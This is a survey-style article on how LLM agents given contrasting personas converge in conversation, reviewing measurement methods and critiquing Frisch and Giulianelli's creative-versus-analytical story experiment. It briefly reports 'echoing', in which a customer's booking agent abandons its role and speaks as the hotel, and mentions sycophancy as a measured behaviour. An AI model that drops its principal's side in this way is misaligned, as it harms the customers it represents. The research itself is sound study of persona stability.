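# Convergence between paired language-model agents with contrasting personas

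## How two agents are given personas and how their convergence is measured

Language-model agents that play contrasting characters sometimes become more alike as they talk to each other. A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation. In this field, an agent is such a model given a character or role, called its persona, and a partner or task. Convergence is a decrease in the measured difference between two agents, whatever the cause.

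Social scientists use groups of agents to simulate groups of people, and a simulated quarrel between a stubborn party and a generous one is of little use if both become generous halfway through. Companies have also begun to let one agent buy from another on behalf of customers, who want their agent to stay on their side. The best-known experiment on convergence, *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024), paired "creative" with "analytical" agents and found that their language grew more alike. The meaning of such a result depends a good deal on how the experimenter sets up the exchange and what they measure.

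### One model in two roles

The same model can play both agents in a conversation. A chatbot carries nothing over from one reply to the next except its context, which is all the text it reads when it writes. The experimenter therefore keeps a separate context for each agent and begins each one with a different system prompt (a standing instruction).

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different instructions. One might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. The first message was a randomly drawn opening line, and a script then passed each copy's reply to the other for eight rounds. A turn here is one message by one agent, and a round is one message by each.

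Call the agents A and B, and number their messages a1, b1, a2 and so on. When each comes to write its third message, it reads the following:

| Agent | Start of its context | Conversation so far | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's system prompt | a1, b1, a2, b2 | a3 |
| B | B's system prompt | a1, b1, a2, b2, a3 | b3 |

Neither agent reads the other's system prompt, so A can only infer B's persona from B's messages, b1 and b2. B's system prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so it makes up a shrinking share of what B reads, while A's messages make up a growing share.

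Other studies vary this design. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), the buying and selling agents also have private goals and private tools, such as a hotel's room inventory, and share only their messages. Frisch and Giulianelli used a much more limited interaction, in which one agent writes a story and another reads it before writing its own. Some experiments pair two copies of one model (self-play), and others pair two different models (mixed play).

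Many researchers base personas on the Big Five personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) created 32 characters by combining one pole of each dimension. One character, for instance, is introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The five models they tested portrayed antagonism, low conscientiousness and neuroticism inconsistently. For antagonistic and unconscientious characters, the researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to give socially desirable answers. Two agents given opposite personas may therefore start out more alike than their prompts suggest, so the experimenter has to measure the initial difference between them.

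### What the instruments can and cannot detect

The easiest way to measure an agent's personality is to give it a questionnaire. The agent rates statements about itself, usually from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to a score for each of the Big Five traits. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the standards that psychologists use for human tests: whether items on the same scale give consistent results, whether two questionnaires give similar scores for the same trait, and whether scores for different traits stay distinct. However, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) showed that rewording the prompt or reordering the answer options shifts the scores by a statistically significant amount.

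Even perfectly stable questionnaire answers might not predict behaviour well. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models Big Five items and then, in the same conversation, tasks that tested risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Human traits also predict single behaviours weakly, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.20. Questions about the specific behaviour were much better predictors, with an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. For sycophancy, though, the correlation collapsed when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

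So it matters whether an agent fills in the questionnaire with the dialogue still in its context. If it does, it may simply be keeping its answers consistent with what it has just read. But its answers can't reflect the partner's influence at all if the context contains only its system prompt.

An agent's questionnaire answers can also miss a change that is clear to someone reading the conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with strong, moderate or weak ADHD symptoms. They scored each agent from 0 to 36, once from its own answers and once from the ratings of three of the seven models, which read the conversation as outside observers. Between turns 6 and 18, the strong-symptom agents' own scores rose by only 0.20, while the observers' scores fell by 3.50.

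Convergence can be measured in the text itself by counting words, usually with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, negations or positive emotion. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) compared a category's rates in two neighbouring messages, a and b, with the formula 1 − |a − b| / (a + b). Identical rates score 1, and if articles make up 6% of one message and 4% of the next, the score is 0.8. The formula treats both speakers alike, so it cannot show which one moved toward the other.

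*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used a directional score, which is the probability that B uses a feature when replying to a message that contains it, minus the probability that B uses it in its replies overall. If B uses a negation in 30% of its replies overall but in 45% of its replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.15. Blevins points out that this score can stay flat through a conversation while the two speakers grow steadily more similar, because constant small adjustments add up.

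Dictionary counts ignore irony, sarcasm and double meanings, an old objection that *Developing and validating the self-transcendent emotion dictionary for text analysis* repeats. *The Reddit cannabis subjective highness rating scale* gives the simplest example, in which a word-by-word count may miss the sense of "not happy".

Text embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An embedding program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, placing passages with similar content near each other, so the distance between two agents' messages measures how much they differ. However, two agents can look alike just because they are discussing the same topic. To correct for this, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics and subtracted each topic's average from every message before measuring distances. Embeddings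 designed to capture style have the same weakness. Developers often train them to recognise whether two texts share an author, but Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) warn in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that the program may learn the subject instead, because authors return to favourite subjects. *StyleDistance* (2024) tries to remove this leakage by training on artificial sets of parallel texts. Messages can also be close in the embedding space without agreeing. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the model Grok's messages drew close while its stated positions stayed apart.

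Convergence can also be measured with a persona classifier, a program trained on texts with known personas to guess which persona wrote a new one. If the personas have merged, its accuracy drops towards chance. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences picked the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of posts and comments, compared with 2.3% by chance. *Speaker Verification in Agent-Generated Conversations* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2024) covers the related task of deciding whether two sets of utterances come from the same speaker. High accuracy is good evidence that some trace of the persona survives, but the trace may be small. A nurse persona that keeps mentioning her ward is easy to identify even if she now talks like her partner in every other way.

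Finally, an experimenter can ask another model to judge the transcript. Shekkizhar and colleagues did this to find agents that had slipped out of their roles, and the judge matched human annotators in 91.1% of the cases they checked. This agreement supports using a judge model for a clear-cut question about roles, but it is weaker support for using one to rate vaguer traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A questionnaire and a judge model can therefore give similar results that differ from human readers' ratings.

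Li and colleagues scored agents with short programs instead of judges. At a given round, they replaced the partner's latest message with a fixed probe question and ran a program on the answer, such as a language detector for the agent that should be speaking French. They could also put A's probe to B to test whether B had adopted A's instruction, in addition to testing whether B had lost its own. This method works only for instructions whose effects a short program can recognise.

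### Four ways for one gap to shrink

In an invented example, agent A has a warm persona, agent B has a cool one, and a trustworthy instrument scores warmth from 0 to 10. A starts at 9 and B at 3, a gap of 6. The example could end in four ways.

| A and B at the end | Gap | Contraction | A's pull towards B | B's pull towards A | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | Both move towards each other |
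| 4 and 3 | 1 | 83% | 0.83 | 0 | Only A moves |
| 10 and 9 | 1 | 83% | −0.17 | 1 | Both go to a third point |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 33% | 0.83 | 0.83 | They exchange styles |

The middle columns borrow two measures from Ko and Geiping. Contraction is the share of the original gap that has disappeared. Pull is how far an agent has travelled along the line from its own reference point to its partner's, so that 1 means it has arrived and a negative number means it has backed away. (Ko and Geiping take as reference points the places where each model ends up in self-play; the starting scores stand in for them here.)

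The gap alone cannot distinguish final scores of 4 and 3 from 10 and 9, since it is 1 in both cases. Pull helps, but it can mislead. In the ending at 10 and 9, B has a pull of exactly 1 and so appears to have adapted fully to its partner, though it might have reached 9 with any partner. When the agents exchange styles and their scores cross smoothly, the gap is briefly zero, and an experimenter who stops there will report complete convergence. By the end of the exchange, a classifier trained on the agents' early messages would misidentify both, while one trained on their late messages would easily tell them apart.

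The ending at 7 and 5 is even more ambiguous, because the agents could reach it without influencing each other, although it looks like the plainest compromise. If the model's default character, without any persona, has a warmth of 6, two agents that each drift back towards 6 will pass through 7 and 5 on the way.

Several related terms therefore need to be kept separate. Convergence describes the gap and covers all four endings. Accommodation is a claim about cause, that a speaker adjusts its language towards that of its particular partner. Persona drift is one agent's movement away from its assigned persona in any direction. If A slid from 9 to 7 and B from 3 to 1, both would have drifted, but the gap would still be 6. Echoing is a narrower and more drastic change. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the word for an agent that abandons its assigned role and takes up its partner's, as when a customer's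 agent, sent to book a room, begins to talk as though it were the hotel. A customer's agent that picks up the hotel's politeness has only accommodated, but a warmth score would not distinguish this from echoing.

### The comparisons that tell them apart

The experimenter can remove the partner to find out what B would have done anyway. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object in *Persistent Personas?* that studies with two conversing models confuse the effect of the partner with that of conversation length. They asked each persona scripted questions for more than 100 rounds, and asked the model the same questions without a persona to find its default. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did nearly the same with a neutral listener instructed to ask simple questions and offer no opinions. In the invented case, if B climbs from 3 to 9 under scripted questions, A's warmth isn't needed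 to explain the climb. If B stays at 3, something about the partner matters, though not necessarily its warmth.

Pairing B with another cool agent narrows down the cause of B's rise. If both warm up to 9, talking to another agent is enough to cause the rise, even without contrasting personas. If both stay near 3, B's rise with A does depend on A being different. Self-play in Ko and Geiping's study is a similar comparison, but the two debaters, which share a model, still argue opposite sides. Ko and Geiping therefore added a version in which both copies were neutral discussants.

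The remaining comparison uses a partner from an unrelated conversation. Blevins and colleagues replaced each reply with an utterance drawn at random from elsewhere in the same collection, to measure how similar the utterances of people who never spoke to each other are. For paired agents, the experimenter can measure whether A's messages are more similar to those of its own B than to those of a B from another run. If they aren't, A has not adjusted to this particular partner, however much its messages have changed.

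A stranger who was discussing a different topic will make the real partner look close merely because A and the partner share a subject. A stranger with the same topic and the same cool persona as the partner gives a strict test, perhaps too strict, since an agent that adapts in the same way to every cool partner will look as if it had not adapted at all. To detect that kind of adaptation, the experimenter has to check whether A stays warm in the pairing with a like-minded partner.

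## The experiment with creative and analytical personas

Frisch and Giulianelli asked whether a prompt can give a language model a personality that shows in its writing as well as in its questionnaire answers, and whether that personality survives after the agent reads something by an agent of the opposite kind. They called the work exploratory, and it used only one model, two personas and one writing task. After reading a partner's story, the two groups of agents wrote much more alike, but their questionnaire answers gave little evidence that the partners had made their personalities more similar.

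### Two personas and a story

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that was several generations old by late 2026. Frisch and Giulianelli ran it at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0.7 the same prompt almost always produces a different text. They treated each response as coming from a separate agent, so the agents in a group shared a model and a persona and differed only because of random word choices.

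The prompt for the "creative" group described a character who is extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The prompt for the "analytical" group described one who is introverted, antagonistic, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. Neither prompt contained the word "creative" or "analytical", and the second label is misleading because people usually expect an analyst to be conscientious. The two researchers chose opposite extremes because a large contrast is easier to measure. They warned readers not to equate the personas with real human types, and set the two names in a special font as a reminder.

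In the solo version of the task, each agent was told to write an 800-word personal story without explicitly mentioning its personality traits. In the interactive version, the agent received the same instruction, followed by the words "Last response to question is" and a story by an agent from the other group. The prompt did not identify the story's author or include a request for a reply. Frisch and Giulianelli call the task collaborative writing, but the model could just as well have treated the story as a sample answer to follow.

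Only the second writer could be influenced by the other, because the first never saw the second's story and neither wrote again. The paper calls this "one turn of one-sided dialogue". The results therefore compare creative agents that had read analytical stories with analytical agents that had read creative stories, and don't show how two agents adapt to each other.

### The language became harder to tell apart

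To compare the stories, the researchers counted words in 62 LIWC categories and trained a simple classifier to predict each writer's persona from the counts. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the stories, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every story had been tested. The classifier was right 98.5% of the time for stories the agents wrote alone and 66.15% of the time for stories they wrote after reading a partner's story. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

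The paper does not state how many agents there were, but the effect sizes and test values in its questionnaire tables are consistent only if each group had about 65. The classifier results also fit a total of 130, since 128 correct out of 130 is 98.5% and 86 out of 130 is 66.15%. The margin of error on the second figure is about plus or minus eight percentage points, so some trace of the personas almost certainly remained. The trace may have been larger than 66% suggests, because a classifier that uses 62 categories but is trained on only 117 stories can easily miss a real difference.

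Frisch and Giulianelli also correlated group membership with the count of each kind of word to see which kinds distinguished the groups. Correlations are positive where the creative agents used more of those words and negative where the analytical agents did. The version in the proceedings of *The 1st Workshop on Personalization of Generative AI Systems* (2024) lists the five strongest categories in each condition. Among agents writing alone, the creative group used more positive emotion words (0.745) and inclusion words, such as "with" and "both" (0.714). The analytical group used more discrepancy words, such as "should" and "would" (−0.726), negative emotion words (−0.606) and insight words, such as "understand" (−0.604).

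After the agents had read a partner's story, the strongest categories were personal pronouns (0.414), sadness (0.394), negative emotion (0.368), discrepancy (0.346) and pronouns in general (0.329). The creative agents now used all five more than the analytical agents did, although words of negative emotion and discrepancy had earlier been typical of the analytical agents. Frisch and Giulianelli concluded that the creative agents had adapted more than the analytical ones.

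### The questionnaires point the other way

The agents also rated themselves on the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory. The solo group did so before and after writing, and the interactive group's published scores were taken after its agents had read and written. The table gives the average scores, with each trait's possible range calculated from the paper's scoring key.

| Trait and possible range | Creative agents, throughout | Analytical, before writing | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after reading a creative story and writing |
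|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (8–40) | 35 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Agreeableness (9–45) | 41 | 11 | 21 | 18 |
| Conscientiousness (9–45) | 36–37 | 18 | 32 | 26 |
| Neuroticism (8–40) | 16 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Openness (10–50) | 47 | 15 | 29 | 22 |

The creative agents' scores stayed the same, while the analytical agents' scores changed most when they had no partner. Writing one story alone raised the analytical agents' average openness from 15 to 29 and their average conscientiousness from 18 to 32.

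On openness, the analytical agents ended closer to the creative group when they wrote alone than when they read a creative partner's story. If the stories had pulled them towards a creative self-description, the reverse should have happened. The two groups started 32 points apart, at 15 and 47. The analytical agents rose to 22 in the interactive version, which narrowed the gap to 25 points, but those that wrote alone ended at 29, which narrowed it to 18. A researcher who had tested only the interactive version might well have reported that the analytical agents were becoming more like their creative partners. The agents that wrote alone also ended closer to the creative group on agreeableness and conscientiousness, while on extraversion the partner made no difference.

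Neuroticism is the exception. The analytical agents rose by more after reading a partner's story than after writing alone, and the difference is statistically significant. It is hard to make much of this, because the two groups were only 3 points apart on neuroticism to begin with and the readers went past the creative group's score. The creative persona never really took on this trait either. Its prompt asked for a neurotic character, yet its score of 16 lies well below the middle of the range. (Elsewhere in the paper the authors describe the creative persona as high on every trait except neuroticism, which matches the scores better than it matches the prompt.)

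Frisch and Giulianelli therefore describe the analytical agents' answers as "inconsistent rather than as aligning" with their partners. The spread of the scores supports this description. Calculated from the published effect sizes, the standard deviation of the analytical agents' openness scores was at most about 4 points before writing and around 7 or 8 afterwards, in both versions of the task. The average of 22 may therefore not describe a typical reader, since some agents could have stayed near 15 while others rose into the thirties.

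The most likely explanation for why writing a story alone changed the answers so much is that the model still had its story in context when it filled in the second questionnaire, and answered partly as the story's narrator. The authors mention the stories' topics and events as possible influences but do not test them. By contrast, in *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), persona agents gave stable answers to the same 44-item inventory before and after dialogues with human users. However, the researchers gave both questionnaires "under the same contextual conditions". If that means they left the dialogue out of the context, the dialogue could not have affected the answers.

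### A partial exchange of styles?

The authors only briefly discuss a second set of correlations in the paper's appendix, between each agent's questionnaire scores before writing and the words in its story. For openness, the five categories with the strongest correlations among agents writing alone changed as follows.

| Word category | Correlation with openness, writing alone | Correlation with openness, after reading a partner's story |
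|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | −0.727 | +0.321 |
| Positive emotion | +0.679 | −0.259 |
| Inclusion | +0.659 | −0.126 |
| Anger | −0.650 | +0.285 |
| Pronouns | −0.637 | +0.275 |

The correlations became weaker, as Frisch and Giulianelli observe, which fits their summary that the language had become more uniform. But every sign in the table also reversed. Across all five traits, 24 of the 25 correlations in their paper changed sign, although several for neuroticism ended too close to zero for the sign to be meaningful.

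If the two groups had simply merged, the correlations should have ended near zero, some slightly positive and some slightly negative. If each group had fully adopted the other's style, the correlations should have kept their size and changed sign. The actual figures lie between these two outcomes. The openness scores formed two distant clusters before writing, one for each persona, so a correlation of −0.259 between openness and positive-emotion words means that the creative agents now used fewer such words than the analytical agents did. The groups seem to have partly exchanged styles, which can shrink a measured gap without the agents settling on a style between the two. This interpretation is based on the paper's tables and is not a claim made in the paper.

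The 24 reversals are far from being 24 independent pieces of evidence, because the creative agents were high on nearly every trait and the analytical agents low, so the five traits mostly repeat a single comparison between the two groups. The five categories for each trait are also the ones that had the strongest correlations in the solo condition, and the most extreme values in one sample tend to be milder in the next. That would explain some of the shrinkage, but not the reversal. With about 130 agents, a correlation beyond roughly 0.17 in either direction is unlikely to be chance, and four of the five reversed correlations for openness exceed that threshold.

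The pattern could arise if models tend to continue in the tone of whatever they have just read. The creative agents read stories with more negative emotion and the analytical agents read stories with more positive emotion, so this tendency would make each group write somewhat like the other. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) found that models mirrored the emotional tone their human co-writers set, though they shifted it in a positive direction. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) similarly found that models tended to elaborate on the existing story while humans introduced the surprises. Neither study used opposed personas, so the results make this explanation plausible for the creative and analytical agents but don't confirm it.

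The group figures also don't show what any single agent did. Suppose that 70% of the agents in each group wrote entirely in the style of the story they had read, and the other 30% kept their own style. The correlation between openness and positive-emotion words would then go from 0.679 to about −0.27, and a classifier trained on the new stories would be right a little under 70% of the time. Both numbers are close to the published ones, but a milder shift in every agent could produce similar figures. The difference matters to anyone who wants agents to keep their personas, because the persona would fail completely in most agents in the first case and weaken a little in all of them in the second.

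Frisch and Giulianelli trained and tested their second classifier on stories from the interactive version, so it could learn whatever new differences had appeared there. Testing a classifier trained only on the solo stories on the interactive ones could show whether the styles had been exchanged. It would be right about half the time if the styles had merged, and wrong more than half the time if they had been exchanged. This check wouldn't require running the old model again, because the researchers' code repository, *Interaction LLMs*, includes their data.

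### Why the creative agents might have adapted more

Frisch and Giulianelli tentatively suggest that the analytical agents adapted less because their prompt had made them closed to experience. This is somewhat plausible, because an agent that faithfully plays a closed-minded character should ignore a stranger's story. Adapting less would then be a sign that the persona was working.

The experiment cannot test this explanation, because the two prompts differ in all five traits. An antagonistic character might also refuse to follow someone else's lead, and an unconscientious one might not make the effort. To isolate openness, a researcher would have to change only that trait. The questionnaire results also fit the explanation poorly. The analytical agents rated themselves as more open after reading and writing, while the creative agents' openness ratings stayed stable.

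The asymmetry is less certain than the fall in classifier accuracy. A correlation between persona and word count measures the difference between the two groups, so it cannot show which one changed. If only the creative agents had changed, matching the analytical agents' level of negative emotion would have brought the correlation from −0.606 to zero. It rose to +0.368, so the creative agents would have had to go further and use more negative words than the analytical agents. Alternatively, the analytical agents may also have changed, using fewer negative words after reading more cheerful stories. In that case both groups adapted, and showing that one adapted more would require each group's average word rates in each condition. The paper reports correlations and a plot of the stories, but not those averages.

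### The limits of the experiment

The paper acknowledges most of the experiment's weaknesses. Besides the single one-sided turn, it mentions that GPT-3.5's stories were not always good and that many broke the rule against mentioning personality, with phrases such as "as an extrovert, I am". The paper notes that this may have affected the word counts. Such phrases may have affected the interaction as well, since a story that announces its narrator's personality gives the reader a description of the partner's persona along with an example of the partner's style. The researchers also found that rewording the task could change the questionnaire results, but did not explore this further. They knew of evidence that GPT-4 wrote better stories, but could not afford to run every experiment on it.

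Personas may also be easier to detect in personal stories than in other settings. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) compared agents with high and low trait prompts in four kinds of dialogue. A personality classifier separated them best in icebreaking conversation and less well in negotiation and a survival task, where the agents had a goal to pursue. The near-perfect accuracy for solo stories might therefore not carry over to agents working on a task. If the same two personas had been negotiating, they might have differed much less to begin with, leaving less room for convergence.

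The most important omission is a comparison with like-minded partners. Frisch and Giulianelli focused on pairs from opposite groups, and the paper reports no results for creative agents reading creative stories or analytical agents reading analytical ones. The main scripts in *Interaction LLMs* also cover only the solo agents and the two mixed pairings. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop from 98.5% to 66.15% came from the contrast between personas. Any 800-word story in the model's context might weaken the effect of the persona prompt somewhat, whoever wrote it.

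Reading any story might make the two groups more alike, but it is hard to see why it would reverse the correlations, leaving the creative agents with more negative words than the analytical agents. The content of the partner's story therefore probably mattered, though how much of the drop it explains is unknown.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) later used this kind of baseline. Principals first talked to principals and teachers to teachers, which gave the usual style of each role. The researchers then measured how far the two adjusted to each other in mixed pairs. Both the high-status and the low-status speaker adjusted strongly in every model family except GPT, the family that Frisch and Giulianelli had used.

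The experiment also doesn't compare an agent's story with stories it had not read, so a creative agent's story might resemble analytical stories in general rather than its partner's in particular. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports a similar result in a game where players describe things to each other over many rounds. The agents' overlap in wording was close to its maximum, but it was just as high between agents that had never been partners.

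The closest comparison with like-minded creative personas comes from *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024). The researchers ran populations of ten agents for ten generations. The agents were all creative, all uncreative, half of each, or given no personality prompt. The mixed population behaved more like the all-creative one, which seems to be the opposite of creative agents giving way to their partners. However, the study used a different measure, how much the texts varied within and between generations. It also had only five runs per condition, and the researchers say they would need more before drawing conclusions.

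### Replications and successors

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication, either with the original model or with the same prompts and task on a newer one. Ko and Geiping cite the experiment among studies of persona drift for its finding that different profiles show different degrees of consistency and alignment. That summary is fair, but the result still rests on one set of about 130 solo stories and another of about the same size.

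Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) wrote the closest successor, *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, which cites the original and moves to real dialogue. They gave two agents high or low levels of each Big Five trait and had them debate topics such as nuclear energy or a universal language, in messages of under 50 words. GPT-4o debated GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 2,020 dialogues per pairing. The published totals imply eight or nine messages per dialogue. Other models then read each debate and guessed whether each speaker was high or low on each trait.

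For agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness, three of these judge models recognised more than 90% of the speakers assigned a high level. They were much worse at recognising speakers assigned a low level, as one would expect if they tended to answer "high" whatever they read. The judges' agreement about extraversion was low, ranging from 0.10 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

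One result does suggest that the partner has an effect. In a LIWC analysis, GPT-4o's language matched its assigned level of agreeableness 68% and 65% of the time when it debated the other two models, but only 52% of the time when it debated DeepSeek. Bhandari and colleagues compare this to how people express their personality differently in different company. They also report that DeepSeek followed its instructions poorly and wrote messages of erratic length, which may have contributed to the lower figure. The comparison changes the partner's model, not its persona. The study also has no solo condition and does not track how the difference between two speakers changes over a debate, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the original finding.

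Frisch and Giulianelli had hoped to continue with several turns of dialogue and to measure syntax and meaning as well as vocabulary. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025), by another group, has since done part of this. Two agents received prompts designed to make their initial language differ, and their sentence structures grew more similar as the conversation went on. The story experiment could not show this kind of convergence over an actual exchange. The 2025 study did not test whether a Big Five persona would persist under the same conditions.

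## The view that the agents accommodate to each other

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, sentence patterns and pace. Language models learn by predicting human text, including dialogue, so they have had many chances to learn that a reply often resembles the message before it. A model playing a cool character opposite a warm one may therefore adapt without being told to, by writing what such a character would plausibly say to a warm partner, since a real cool person would probably become a little warmer.

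If this explanation is right, convergence is not a failure of the persona, because a simulated negotiator who never borrowed a phrase from the other side would be less realistic than one who did. An experimenter can test the explanation by checking whether each agent becomes more like its own partner than like agents it has never interacted with, and whether a different partner moves it in a different direction.

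### What theories of human conversation predict

Researchers who study adaptation in language models draw mainly on three accounts of why people adapt, and the accounts differ on who should move.

Howard Giles and other social psychologists, who began developing communication accommodation theory in the 1970s, treat adaptation as something speakers do for a purpose. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, list the main purposes. People converge when they want the other person's approval and expect the benefits to outweigh the effort, or when they want to be understood. They keep their own style, or exaggerate it, when they want to stress that they belong to a different group or to distance themselves from the other person. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in a later review with the same main title, add that people accommodate towards those they respect and those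 with higher status.

Speakers adapt to how they expect the other person to talk, which may differ from how that person actually talks. Gallois and colleagues describe conversations between people of unequal status in which the high-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the low-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Both thought they were converging, but objective measures showed their speech diverging. An agent could likewise accommodate to a stereotype of its partner while the measured difference between them grew.

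*Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) explains how speakers adapt to each other without appealing to social motives. In its interactive alignment account, hearing a word or construction makes a person more likely to use it soon afterwards, which is called priming. In one experiment it describes, two people took turns describing pictures, and one of them was secretly following a script. If the script said "the cowboy offering the robber the banana" rather than "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber", the other person tended to use the same construction for the next picture. The tendency was stronger when the two descriptions shared a verb, which Pickering and Garrod take as evidence that similarity at one level of language spreads to others. Each speaker hears the other, so both should adapt. In this account, speakers can clear up ordinary misunderstandings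 without a mental model of their partner, and need one only when these simple mechanisms fail.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed a third account in 1996, based on what they call conceptual pacts. A pact is a temporary agreement between two particular people about how to think of something and what to call it. Two people sorting pictures of shoes, for example, might settle on calling one shoe "the loafer". According to Pickering and Garrod's summary, studies by Clark and his colleagues found that partners come to share such expressions, shorten them with repetition and modify them when the partner changes.

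The three accounts lead to different expectations for a pair made up of an agreeable agent and an antagonistic one.

| Account | Why speakers adapt | What the pair should do |
|---|---|---|
| Communication accommodation theory | To win approval, or to be understood | The agreeable agent moves, and the antagonistic one stays put or moves away |
| Interactive alignment | Language they have just heard is easier to reuse | Both move, whatever their characters |
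| Conceptual pacts | To be sure they mean the same thing | Both adopt shared names for things, and may drop them with a new partner |

The studies of agents so far don't clearly favour accommodation theory, automatic alignment or conceptual pacts. Frisch and Giulianelli's creative agents, which were also the agreeable ones, seemed to adapt more, as accommodation theory would suggest, but the data leave that difference uncertain. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, both the high-status and the low-status speaker adjusted strongly in most model families. Automatic alignment explains this at least as well as a theory in which the subordinate does most of the adapting. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* reports that agents' wording overlapped just as much with strangers' as with partners', which is hard to reconcile with conceptual pacts, since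 a pact belongs to one pair.

### A dialogue system with a separate setting for accommodation

Before large language models, programmers who wanted characters to accommodate to each other had to build the behaviour in. Isard, Brockmann and Oberlander (2006), in *Individuality and Alignment in Generated Dialogues*, built it into CRAG-2, a program in which two characters with Big Five personality settings talk about a film. They argued that accommodation between computer characters is visible only if they start out different.

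For each utterance the program generated up to 3,000 paraphrases of the same opinion and chose the one with the highest probability. The probability of each word came from a weighted average:

P(word) = (1 − w) × P(word | persona) + w × P(word | partner's last utterance)

The first term came from samples of ordinary conversation and of writing by people with the character's personality. The second came from whatever the partner had just said. The weight w, between 0 and 1, represented the character's tendency to accommodate.

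In their example, Eddie complains about "the humour". With w at 0, Stan agrees that "the comedy was a bit dull". At 0.05 he says "the humour", though he still answers Eddie's remark about "the dialogue" with one about "the script". At 0.1 he repeats "the dialogue" as well, and three of his four utterances begin with "I mean", as all of Eddie's do. A small weight changed Stan's vocabulary and some of his sentence structure. Because the two weights add up to 1, Stan could accommodate more only by giving less weight to his own persona.

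Isard and colleagues also wanted characters to differ in how readily they accommodate, because people may differ too. They cite an experiment in which people with moderate neuroticism picked up the use of passive sentences from a partner more readily than people with high or low neuroticism, while extraversion made no difference. If models had learned this pattern from human text, the extreme personas that experimenters tend to use would be poor choices for observing accommodation.

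Gill, Brockmann and Oberlander (2012), in *Perceptions of Alignment and Personality in Generated Dialogue*, later tested CRAG-2 on 80 human judges. The characters had opposite levels of extraversion or neuroticism. One was always agreeable and conscientious, and the other disagreeable and unconscientious. In half the dialogues, the agreeable character accommodated, with w at 0.7. The judges read short dialogues and said which character scored higher on each trait.

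Accommodation did not significantly change the judges' overall accuracy, though they became worse at judging agreeableness and better at judging conscientiousness. So one character can copy much of another's wording while readers still recognise most of their differences. A fall in a word-based measure of difference is therefore weak evidence that a persona has disappeared.

The judges also thought that the characters got on worse and the conversation was less smooth in the accommodating dialogues. This may not count against accommodation theory, because a weight of 0.7 produced something close to parroting. When one character said "I mean I didn't think that the story was great", the other replied "I mean the story wasn't great". In a follow-up analysis, Gill and colleagues found that readers liked similarity of topic, opinion and construction but disliked repeated words. Giles and Gardikiotis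 say that convergence improves rapport when speakers calibrate it well and can harm it when they don't.

### Seventeen GPT-4o personas

Large language models have no accommodation weight for a programmer to set, so if they accommodate, they do it without a special mechanism. The best evidence that they do comes from *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, by Florian Kandra, Vera Demberg and Alexander Koller. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 17 "language personas", including one that was poetic and evocative, one that was hesitant and unsure, and one that was bold and unapologetic. These personas prescribe a way of speaking, not a whole character, so a change in an agent's sentences is a change in what the prompt specified.

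The researchers paired every persona with every other, producing 136 conversations on the question "What makes a day a good day?" They discarded 12 that got stuck in repeating patterns and analysed the other 124. They did not ask the agents to adapt, but they used a system prompt instructing each one to "behave as in a normal conversation", and people normally adapt to each other in conversation.

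To compare sentence structure separately from vocabulary, they used a parser, a program that breaks each sentence into grammatical rules, such as that a noun phrase consists of an article, an adjective and a noun. They then split each conversation into two halves and dropped a small part in the middle, so that it would not count if an agent immediately echoed the last message.

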